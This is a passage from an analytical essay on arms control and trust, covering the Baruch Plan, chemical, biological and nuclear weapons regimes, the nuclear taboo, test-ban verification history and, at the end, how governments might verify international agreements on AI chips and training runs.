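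The Soviet position did shift slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by historian David Holloway, draws on papers from Stalin's files. In October, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation complained to Moscow that the delegation's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

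At the end of December, the Commission approved a report that largely followed Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. In 1947, the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans wanted to settle what would happen to the nuclear fuel inside, and the Soviets refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destroying the weapons. The Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

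### France and Britain between the wars

France and Britain had argued over a similar question in the 1920s. France had the strongest army in Europe, but Germany had a much larger population and might one day rearm. In 1919, Britain and the United States had promised to defend France against a German attack. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one, which depended on it, lapsed. French governments therefore wanted firm security guarantees before they reduced their forces. British governments tended to think that large armaments were a cause of war, so disarmament would make everyone safer. They were also reluctant to promise to fight on the Continent.

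The Geneva Protocol of 1924 was an attempt to link collective security to disarmament. Its members would submit their disputes to arbitration and join in sanctions against an aggressor, but these duties would begin only once a conference had adopted a plan for reducing arms. Britain rejected the protocol in 1925, partly because its navy would have had to do much of the work of enforcing sanctions. Later that year, Britain did guarantee France's border with Germany in the Locarno treaties.

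France still did not feel safe enough to disarm. When the World Disarmament Conference opened in 1932, the French proposed an armed force for the League of Nations, the British preferred limits on particular weapons, and the Germans demanded equal treatment. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933. Locarno is some evidence against putting security first, because a real guarantee did not lead to disarmament. But the guarantee covered only Germany's western borders, and France also had allies to the east of Germany.

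In both disputes, the state with the most arms to give up wanted guarantees first. This suggests that governments choose the order that suits their military position and justify it on principle afterwards. If the Soviet Union alone had possessed the bomb in 1946, Gromyko would probably not have offered to destroy it within three months.

### Was the order of steps the real obstacle?

Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, called the timing of the bombs' elimination "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. But a government can also use a dispute over order to refuse something it does not want in any order. A good deal of evidence suggests that neither government wanted an agreement it could realistically get.

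In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin might therefore have built the bomb regardless of what the Americans did, or because he expected them to keep theirs. The crash programme doesn't settle which, because a state in an assurance game also builds weapons while it distrusts its rival. His hostility to inspectors is stronger evidence that he would have built the bomb regardless, because he could not have got the Americans to disarm without some inspection.

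Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock, whom they cite, thinks Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. This view is less convincing for the original version, since Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants believed in it.

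Secrecy made both governments less willing to compromise. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the US Air Force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. American officials were therefore deciding whether to part with an arsenal whose size most of them did not know. They also had much less reason to trade away their monopoly because they expected it to last far longer than it did. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put the likely range at five to twenty years, and the Soviet test came after a little over three.

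Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise a deeper problem with secrecy, which was that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb in the Soviet Union. Changing the order of steps does not remove this danger as long as one side has bombs while the other is opening its territory.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think only very different circumstances could have saved the talks, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe and Asia. Joseph Lieberman was more hopeful in his 1970 history *The Scorpion and the Tarantula*, which Wu summarises. He suggested that the Soviets might have felt secure enough to let inspectors in if the United States had accepted Eastern Europe as their sphere of influence.

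Wu rightly says nobody could prove or disprove this. Lieberman wrote before historians could see Stalin's papers, and what they have found since mostly counts against Lieberman's view. But the Soviet record is still much thinner than the American one, and Stalin did approve at least the words "international control" in November 1946. On both views, a settlement in Europe would have helped, and the disagreement is mainly over how likely one was.

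### Could both sides have moved together?

Moving at the same time does not reduce the trust required, though it sounds fairer than making one side go first. If both states in the assurance game above must disarm completely on the same day, each needs to be about 92% sure that the other will disarm, because neither can wait to see what the other does.

Simultaneous moves become much safer if the states divide them into small steps, as Schelling's two donors do with their contributions. With ten equal steps, a state that trusts a cheat can stop after losing 1 point instead of 10. If a cheat would reveal itself at the first step, the confidence each state needs in the other falls to about 37%.

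The United States could have divided its side of the exchange this way by giving up a few bombs at a time. Dividing its side would have been much harder for the Soviet Union, because the first good survey of its uranium and plants might have revealed most of what an attacker needed to know. If the first step carried 60% of the possible loss instead of 10%, the required confidence would rise again, to about 76%.

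A better first exchange might have been a halt to American bomb production in return for the start of the Soviet survey. Inspectors could have watched the American plants, whose locations were already public, and the United States could have restarted them if the Soviets cheated. The halt would also have mattered, because the American stockpile grew to 13 bombs by the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Acheson left open whether production should stop at the outset when he sent the consultants' plan to the secretary of state, and Baruch then proposed stopping it only after effective control was in place. Even with an early halt, the Soviets would have had to reveal possible targets to a country that still had several atomic bombs, and Stalin might well have refused.

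Governments did consider less rigid sequences. An American plan of December 1945 would have allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. In January 1952, according to a US government chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the Soviet Union proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control should take effect at the same time. By then both sides had the bomb, so the United States would not have been disarming alone. The two governments had moved closer on when control should begin, but the Soviet proposal still restricted the control body's right to interfere. They still disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do, and reached no agreement.

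## Which came first for other dangerous technologies?

In 1946, negotiators tried and failed to agree on a single treaty that would ban atomic bombs and create a body to enforce the ban. In the decades before and after, states dealt with dangerous weapons more gradually, with either rules or inspectors coming first.

| Case | What came first | What came later | Why states were interested | Main failures |
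|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Rules against use in war (1899 and 1925) | A ban on possession, with inspectors (1993) | Fear of retaliation; gas rarely won battles | Germany, Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria used gas |
| Biological weapons | A ban on possession (1972) | Talks on inspection, which collapsed in 2001 | Doubtful military value; fear that a cheap weapon would spread | The Soviet Union secretly built a large programme |
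| Spread of nuclear weapons | An agency with inspectors (1957) | A treaty against acquiring them (1968) | Access to civilian technology; fear of more nuclear-armed rivals | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea left |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Non-use after 1945, and a norm by about 1960 | Partial legal limits from 1967; a treaty banning use in 2017 | Fear of retaliation and escalation | No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty |

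### Chemical weapons

In 1899, most of Europe's great powers promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which German officials could say were not projectiles. Other armies then used gas too, and it killed roughly 90,000 people during the war.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Its members could still make and store these weapons, and there were no inspections. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so the ban relied on the threat of retaliation, as tit for tat does.

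The ban on gas warfare worked best where both sides could retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, against opponents who could not. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had large stocks and neither used them on the battlefield, although Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes this as the first time that armies had left a weapon unused after using it successfully in the previous war. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of this, but the norm helped too. Many officers disliked gas and had prepared poorly for it, which made it less tempting.

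Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 but used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 its forces also killed up to 5,000 people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks on Iran, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for them, partly because several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

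By 1990 the interests of the main powers had changed. The Cold War was ending, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and both had seen gas spread to the Middle East. Chemical companies, which would have to admit the inspectors, helped work out the procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, with the inspectorate that Rhodes and Kemp describe. By 2023, its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under inspection, something the protocol had never attempted.

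The inspectorate did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia had protected it in the Security Council. The institution was good at establishing what had happened but much less able to punish a government with a powerful ally.

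### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. It also had good reason to discourage a weapon that poorer states could make cheaply. Its situation was close to the bottom row of the earlier payoff table, where restraint is the best choice for a large nuclear power whatever others do.

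The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Negotiators left out inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed and which many Western officials thought either impossible or not worth a long argument. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the accused might have a veto.

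The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted a military cause only in 1992.

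The cover story suggests that the norm had some force, because a government that felt free to make these weapons would not have needed a cover story. But the norm did not change what happened in the laboratories. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. If Soviet leaders had made the same assumption, they may have been in an assurance game, and earlier visits might have helped. But Alibek, as a defector, had reasons to present himself as misled, and the leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway.

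The difference in how the chemical and biological weapons conventions have fared may come from the weapons as well as from inspectors. An army needs thousands of tonnes of gas and somewhere to store it, whereas a vaccine plant can grow dangerous bacteria within weeks and destroy the evidence nearly as fast. Negotiators spent 1995 to 2001 drafting an inspection system for the biological convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The United States may have exaggerated these problems, but inspectors might still have achieved less with biological weapons than they did with gas.

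### Nuclear inspectors before a nuclear treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed a far more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its job was to help countries use nuclear technology for energy and medicine, and to check that they did not divert what they received to weapons.

No general rule against acquiring nuclear weapons existed at the time. Britain was building up its arsenal, and France and China tested their first bombs in 1960 and 1964. Governments joined the agency to get reactors and training, or to sell reactors without helping a buyer make bombs. This is fairly close to Mitrany's method of starting with a practical task.

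The IAEA's inspections also started small, with a visit to a Norwegian research reactor in 1962. India and the Soviet Union objected to strong controls, but the Soviet Union dropped its opposition around 1963. By then it had more experience of the agency, but its interests had also changed, because it had become more worried about West Germany and China getting the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their arsenals for the time being, but promised to pursue disarmament. The others gave up the right to acquire such weapons and had to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Bates had asked who would pay to create an enforcer. By 1968 that problem was largely solved, because the negotiators could assign the work to the IAEA, which had eleven years' experience and which its members already valued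 for other reasons.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty and the agency deserve some credit, but it is hard to say how much. Many members never wanted a bomb, as Downs and colleagues would expect, since states choose which promises to make. Others, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, relied on American protection and faced American pressure.

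The agency's approach also had drawbacks. Canada supplied India with a reactor in the 1950s in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. In Iraq, inspectors visited declared buildings at one site throughout the 1980s while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings nearby. Governments agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997, after the Gulf War had exposed the programme. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

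### How nuclear non-use became a norm

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Habit, fear, or a norm could explain that record. Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed against using them, by which she means a widely shared belief that nobody may use these weapons first. Her evidence is mainly what leaders and citizens said about the bomb and how that changed, along with the laws and military policies that followed. She does not treat non-use itself as proof.

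In 1945 there was little sign of a taboo on using nuclear weapons. About 86% of Americans polled approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But President Truman stopped further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the bombs under civilian control, which set them apart from ordinary weapons.

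The United Nations made the same distinction between atomic and ordinary weapons. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include both atomic weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had tried to avoid that comparison. They had played down reports of radiation sickness from Japan, apparently because they feared people would see the bomb as a kind of poison gas.

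Public opposition to nuclear weapons grew in the 1950s. The communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition against them in 1950, and about 500 million people signed it. The Soviet Union backed the petition to weaken the United States, but many signers did not share that aim. From 1954, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests led scientists, churches and students to join a movement that neither superpower controlled.

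Tannenwald's best evidence is that the American government noticed the norm against using nuclear weapons and tried to get rid of it. In October 1953, Secretary of State Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States had to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The same month, the government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. Dulles argued publicly for years that small nuclear weapons were much like conventional ones. By 1957 he had accepted that world opinion was not ready for their use, and that using them in a local war would make the United States look ruthless. A year later, Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion.

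These men complained in private about a constraint they disagreed with, so they had little reason to invent it. Their complaints are also hard to reconcile with the idea that norms simply reflect what the strongest state wants.

Legal limits came later and were incomplete. According to Tannenwald, the first one the United States accepted was the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 the nuclear powers gave political assurances about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The World Court held in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake.

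This casts some doubt on premise 3, that rivals need an institution to spread a norm and protect those who follow it. The United Nations did help to spread this norm, and Tannenwald gives it a central role, but it could not protect those who followed the norm. Its Atomic Energy Commission failed at everything governments had set it up to do, yet it still contributed to the idea that atomic weapons were different from other weapons.

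### Fear, working ties or a taboo?

The main rival explanation is deterrence. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) summarises it as the view that states have held back because a nuclear attack would probably bring one in return. This explanation fits relations between the superpowers from about 1960, when each could destroy the other.

Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for nuclear restraint before 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and in later wars against states without one. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald also points out that the superpower stalemate became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared.

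A defender of deterrence can reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers. Nuclear weapons might also have been of little use. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that the weapons would have few good targets in Vietnam and might provoke nuclear attacks on American bases. A general who rejects a weapon for those reasons is not observing a taboo. In practice the motives are hard to separate, because a leader may avoid nuclear use out of a purely selfish fear of blame, and there would be no blame to fear without a norm.

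Harry Hannah, a retired CIA officer, offers another explanation in South Asian Voices' *Waning Nuclear Taboo in South Asia*. He thinks the nuclear taboo exists mostly in public debate and has little influence on the people who design, buy and operate nuclear forces. Soviet public opinion hardly affected policy, and he takes the reported work on smallpox as a sign that parts of the Soviet system did not think in terms of taboos. In his view, the talks, agreements and military contacts that followed the Cuban missile crisis did more than the taboo to keep the peace. For example, navies followed agreed rules when their ships met, and American planners built the limits of SALT II into their programmes even though the United States never ratified it.

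Hannah is probably right that such ties influenced daily decisions more than moral feeling did. But most of them date from after 1962, so they cannot explain why nobody used the bomb in the seventeen years before. The norm may have done more at first and the ties more later. Hannah wants India and Pakistan to build their own ties because Tannenwald's later work finds the taboo weakening in India, and it was always weaker in Pakistan.

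### Would the public use the bomb?

If there is a taboo against nuclear weapons, people should reject them even when they work better than the alternative. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on a sample of Americans. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success. The researchers varied the conventional attack's chance of success and asked people which attack they preferred.

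| Chance that the conventional attack succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | Just under a fifth |
| 70% | Almost two-fifths |
| 45% | About half |

People with no aversion to nuclear weapons should have split about evenly when the two attacks were equally effective, so the top row does show an aversion. But halving the effectiveness of the conventional attack overcame that aversion for many respondents. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues conclude that the public's aversion is weak and has few features of a taboo.

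Later surveys mostly support the same conclusion. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino found that nearly 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. A researcher writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, ran experiments in the United States and India and found that between 37% and 54% of participants supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. However, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments begun in 2019 with variations on the Iranian scenario, finds no general human attitude to nuclear use, because attitudes depend so much on the context and the person.

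Several things limit what these figures can show. The targets in the *Lawfare* experiments had no nuclear weapons, and al-Qaeda had not finished its bomb in the invented story, so respondents didn't have to consider immediate nuclear retaliation. The respondents were also members of the public, who don't decide whether to launch. Someone who picks the nuclear option may also be following a different norm. Larkin and Goddard point out that a small, precise nuclear weapon might kill fewer people than a conventional campaign, in which case the taboo would conflict with the duty to limit harm. Their paper *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that the surveys are impressive but argues that the theory behind them is weak.

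The surveys do weaken one part of Tannenwald's account, at least for now. In the 1950s, public opinion restrained leaders who did not share the taboo. If about half the public would now prefer a nuclear attack when it worked better than a conventional one, a leader like Dulles might meet less resistance. That matters more as the United States, Russia and China invest in smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons.

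### Nuclear norms and treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The president of the General Assembly said that, for the first time since 1972, no binding limits remained, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The norm against nuclear war has so far outlasted the limits, at least in words. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls their declaration modest because it commits them only to a dialogue, but adds that the United States and Russia still carry out many of the risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War. Hannah considers ties of this kind the most important.

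The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force with 191 parties, but in May its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the conference president went through four drafts. He had dropped passages on no first use and on a successor to New START by the last draft, but members still could not agree on one paragraph about Iran. The American delegate blamed Iran for refusing access to inspectors, while Iran's delegate blamed the United States and Israel for attacking his country. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The 1968 bargain depended on the promise of such talks, and non-nuclear members have waited more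 than half a century for the five to keep it.

The comprehensive test ban shows that an institution can be built before its treaty takes effect. Only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty have done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet more than 90% of the 337 facilities in the monitoring network are already in place, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. That restraint now looks less secure, because in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

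The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and has 75 parties, is the first to ban the use and possession of nuclear weapons outright. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The norm against using nuclear weapons now has a treaty behind it, but the treaty does not bind any state that has them.

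### How far can the comparison go?

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the order of steps from the effects of other differences, such as how useful the weapon was and how easily a state could hide it. The cases also influenced each other, so they can't be treated as four separate tests. Campaigners against the atomic bomb used the ban on gas as a model, and the Biological Weapons Convention came out of talks that had also covered chemical weapons.

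The record also depends on which cases are included. All four cases here produced a norm or an institution that scholars still study, and a list of weapons that states never managed to restrict would show a much worse record. Adding the Montreal Protocol would make the record look better, but it covers refrigerants rather than weapons.

Even the order depends on which event is taken as the start. If nuclear cooperation began with the United Nations commission of January 1946, an institution came before the taboo. But the General Assembly called that same month for atomic energy to be used only for peaceful purposes, so one could equally say that a norm preceded the IAEA by eleven years. Two of the four rows in the table would then change places. The dates for chemical weapons are just as arguable, since rules against poison in war are far older than 1899.

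Another problem is that scholars often infer norms from the behaviour the norms are supposed to explain. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of a taboo than it seems. If there had been no taboo and the chance of use had been 1% every year, the chance of no use over the whole period would still have been about 44%. At 5% a year it would have been under 2%, so the record rules out a very high yearly risk, but it can't show what kept the risk down. Dulles's private complaint in 1953 is better evidence on that question, because he made it when the weapons were available and his government wanted to be free to use them.

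## Can verification take the place of trust?

Rivals with few shared values and no powerful body above them might still restrain themselves if each can see what the other is doing. Trusting a rival here means expecting it to comply even when it could cheat unnoticed. Good verification makes cheating hard to hide, so a state needs less of this trust. Premise 2 of the circle, that confidence can come only from a norm or an institution, leaves out what a state can learn from its own satellites and seismographs.

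Verification can also make an untrustworthy state behave better. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a state that builds secretly gets 5, or 1 if its rival catches it in time and builds too. If *v* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating gets the state 5 − 4*v* on average. Joint restraint gets it 3, so it prefers restraint once *v* is above 50%. If the prize for successful cheating is 20 instead of 5, *v* has to be above about 89%.

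### Counting missiles from orbit

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Each government used "national technical means", mainly photographs from its own satellites.

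Article V of the interim agreement, *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification or deliberately concealing things from them. Article VI required both sides to use a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise questions about compliance. So SALT included a norm and an institution, but neither was strong. The commission had no inspectors and could not punish anyone.

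The 1946 plan had failed partly because inspectors would have shown the Americans what to bomb. Satellites eased that problem too. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile bases since the early 1960s, so the Soviet Union gave away little more by agreeing not to hide the bases.

However, negotiators could limit only what they could count by satellite. A satellite photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside, and the agreement did not limit warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States was then concentrating on missiles that could each carry several warheads. Later treaties set more demanding limits and allowed on-site inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each country. Under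 New START, signed in 2010, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year and check how many warheads were on a particular missile.

### A limit that was hard to measure

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators wrote the treaty in only about three weeks. They left the limit blank, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, settled it in Moscow. It helped that both countries had nearly finished developing their largest warheads and had much less need for very big tests.

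Each side would estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismographs, but the same bomb produces a stronger signal in hard rock than in softer ground. Seismic magnitude typically rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the local rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who does not correct for it will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons will then look like one of about 377 kilotons.

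The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, had hard rock of this kind. Strong signals from tests there made some Americans suspect cheating, and the Senate would not approve the treaty. The two sides had agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on past explosions, which would have helped settle the matter. But the exchange was due only when they ratified the treaty, so doubts about measurement were holding it up.

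According to Timerbaev, both governments kept to the limit anyway for about 15 years. The United States quietly sent 13 inquiries about suspicious Soviet tests between 1976 and 1985, and the Soviet Union quietly sent eight about American ones. So this restraint did not depend on accurate verification. But neither side badly wanted to exceed the limit, so the case is weak evidence about agreements that require a larger sacrifice.

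### The Joint Verification Experiment

By 1987 the two governments were arguing about how to measure explosions. The Soviets preferred seismographs many miles away, while the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which requires a cable in a shaft a few yards from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave at first, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the Soviets had objected that such close access might let Americans spy on their nuclear secrets, but they later dropped the objection.

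The Soviet authorities had already let American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) reported. At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to go much further and try both methods on real nuclear explosions, one in each country. Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in May 1988.

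On 17 August 1988, Soviet and American scientists worked side by side to measure the explosion of an American nuclear bomb in Nevada. In September they did the same with a Soviet bomb at Semipalatinsk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* reports that when a huge American transport plane landed near Semipalatinsk, someone living nearby asked, "Is this war?" The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was carried out only to test the measuring methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. American participants also saw Soviet yields and rock samples from the Soviet site for the first time.

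Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that the American explosion reached 180 kilotons, although the agreed maximum was 150. Timerbaev adds that the Americans were upset and asked the Soviets not to mention it in public. If Mikhailov was right, a government can break a limit by misjudging its own bomb, and its rival cannot tell from even an accurate measurement whether the breach was deliberate.

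In June 1990, the two governments signed new verification protocols that let each side take rock samples at the other's test site and measure larger explosions close up. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

The experiment shows that rivals can develop a measuring method together while a treaty is stalled, and then use it to bring the treaty into force. Each side could rely on instruments it had tested itself, and did not have to believe the other's figures. But the experiment began with some trust already in place. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes it as a product of the thaw after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Verification and trust seem to have grown together in this case. Mikhailov thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists,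 and another Soviet participant said the two teams had built trust step by step.

### Particles that carry a label

In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) argue more boldly that arms control worked from SALT to New START because technical verification made trust "unnecessary as a precondition". They want to apply this lesson to stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the Earth by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Three of them work for Stardust Labs, a company that researches this technology, and the fourth advises it, so they have an interest in showing that states could manage the technology. They also say that deploying it now would be premature.

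Under their proposal, states would agree on how much sunlight the particles may reflect, and any state with suitable instruments could measure the effect. By their figures, 17 million tonnes of particles would reflect about 2.5 watts per square metre, and a member that secretly added another million tonnes would increase the effect by about 6%. Factories would build trace elements or isotopes into their particles as labels, so that the culprit could be identified even after the wind had mixed everyone's particles together. A second, secret signature would expose anyone who copied another factory's label.

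A technology used in the stratosphere can be designed so that others can check it without any government's permission. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, need a government to let them into a building. Few dangerous technologies can be checked without such permission.

The historical claim is less convincing. SALT limited things that each side could already see, and the joint experiment followed a political thaw. Yahav and colleagues describe two cases in which good monitoring was not enough. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, largely because of wider disputes. The monitoring network for the comprehensive test ban detected all six North Korean tests, yet the treaty has never entered into force. Yahav and colleagues conclude that these tools are necessary but not sufficient. But both sides observed the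 1974 limit for years without a reliable way to measure it, so even "necessary" is too strong in that case.

### What could governments check about AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is digital and difficult to detect. But companies train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, so governments can try to track the chips.

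*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers what governments could check if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none were removed. Governments could verify the rough location of future chips by measuring how quickly they respond to servers in known places, though a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

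Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of it in a computing centre that both sides trust. The data centre would have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run. Another method is to let chips exchange data quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they would be inefficient at training one large model together.

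A state could get around a limit on large training runs by spreading one run across many smaller data centres, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power, which makes any fixed limit less strict over time. Governments may also want to test each other's models. Secure hardware could help confirm that they are testing the right model, but the tests themselves are still unreliable.

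Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, by relying on physical access while better tools are developed. But they assume strong political support for an agreement from the start. Their study is therefore good evidence that governments that want an agreement would have usable ways to verify it, but not that better tools would persuade reluctant governments to cooperate.

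*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious idea, attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. Rivals would have to trust the processor's design. Each bloc could supply its own processor and have the chip lock if the two processors disagreed, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure protecting the processors. Aarne and Petrie also think the system would eventually need retaliation against cheats and an international body to set standards and oversee production, so this form of verification would not remove the need for an institution.

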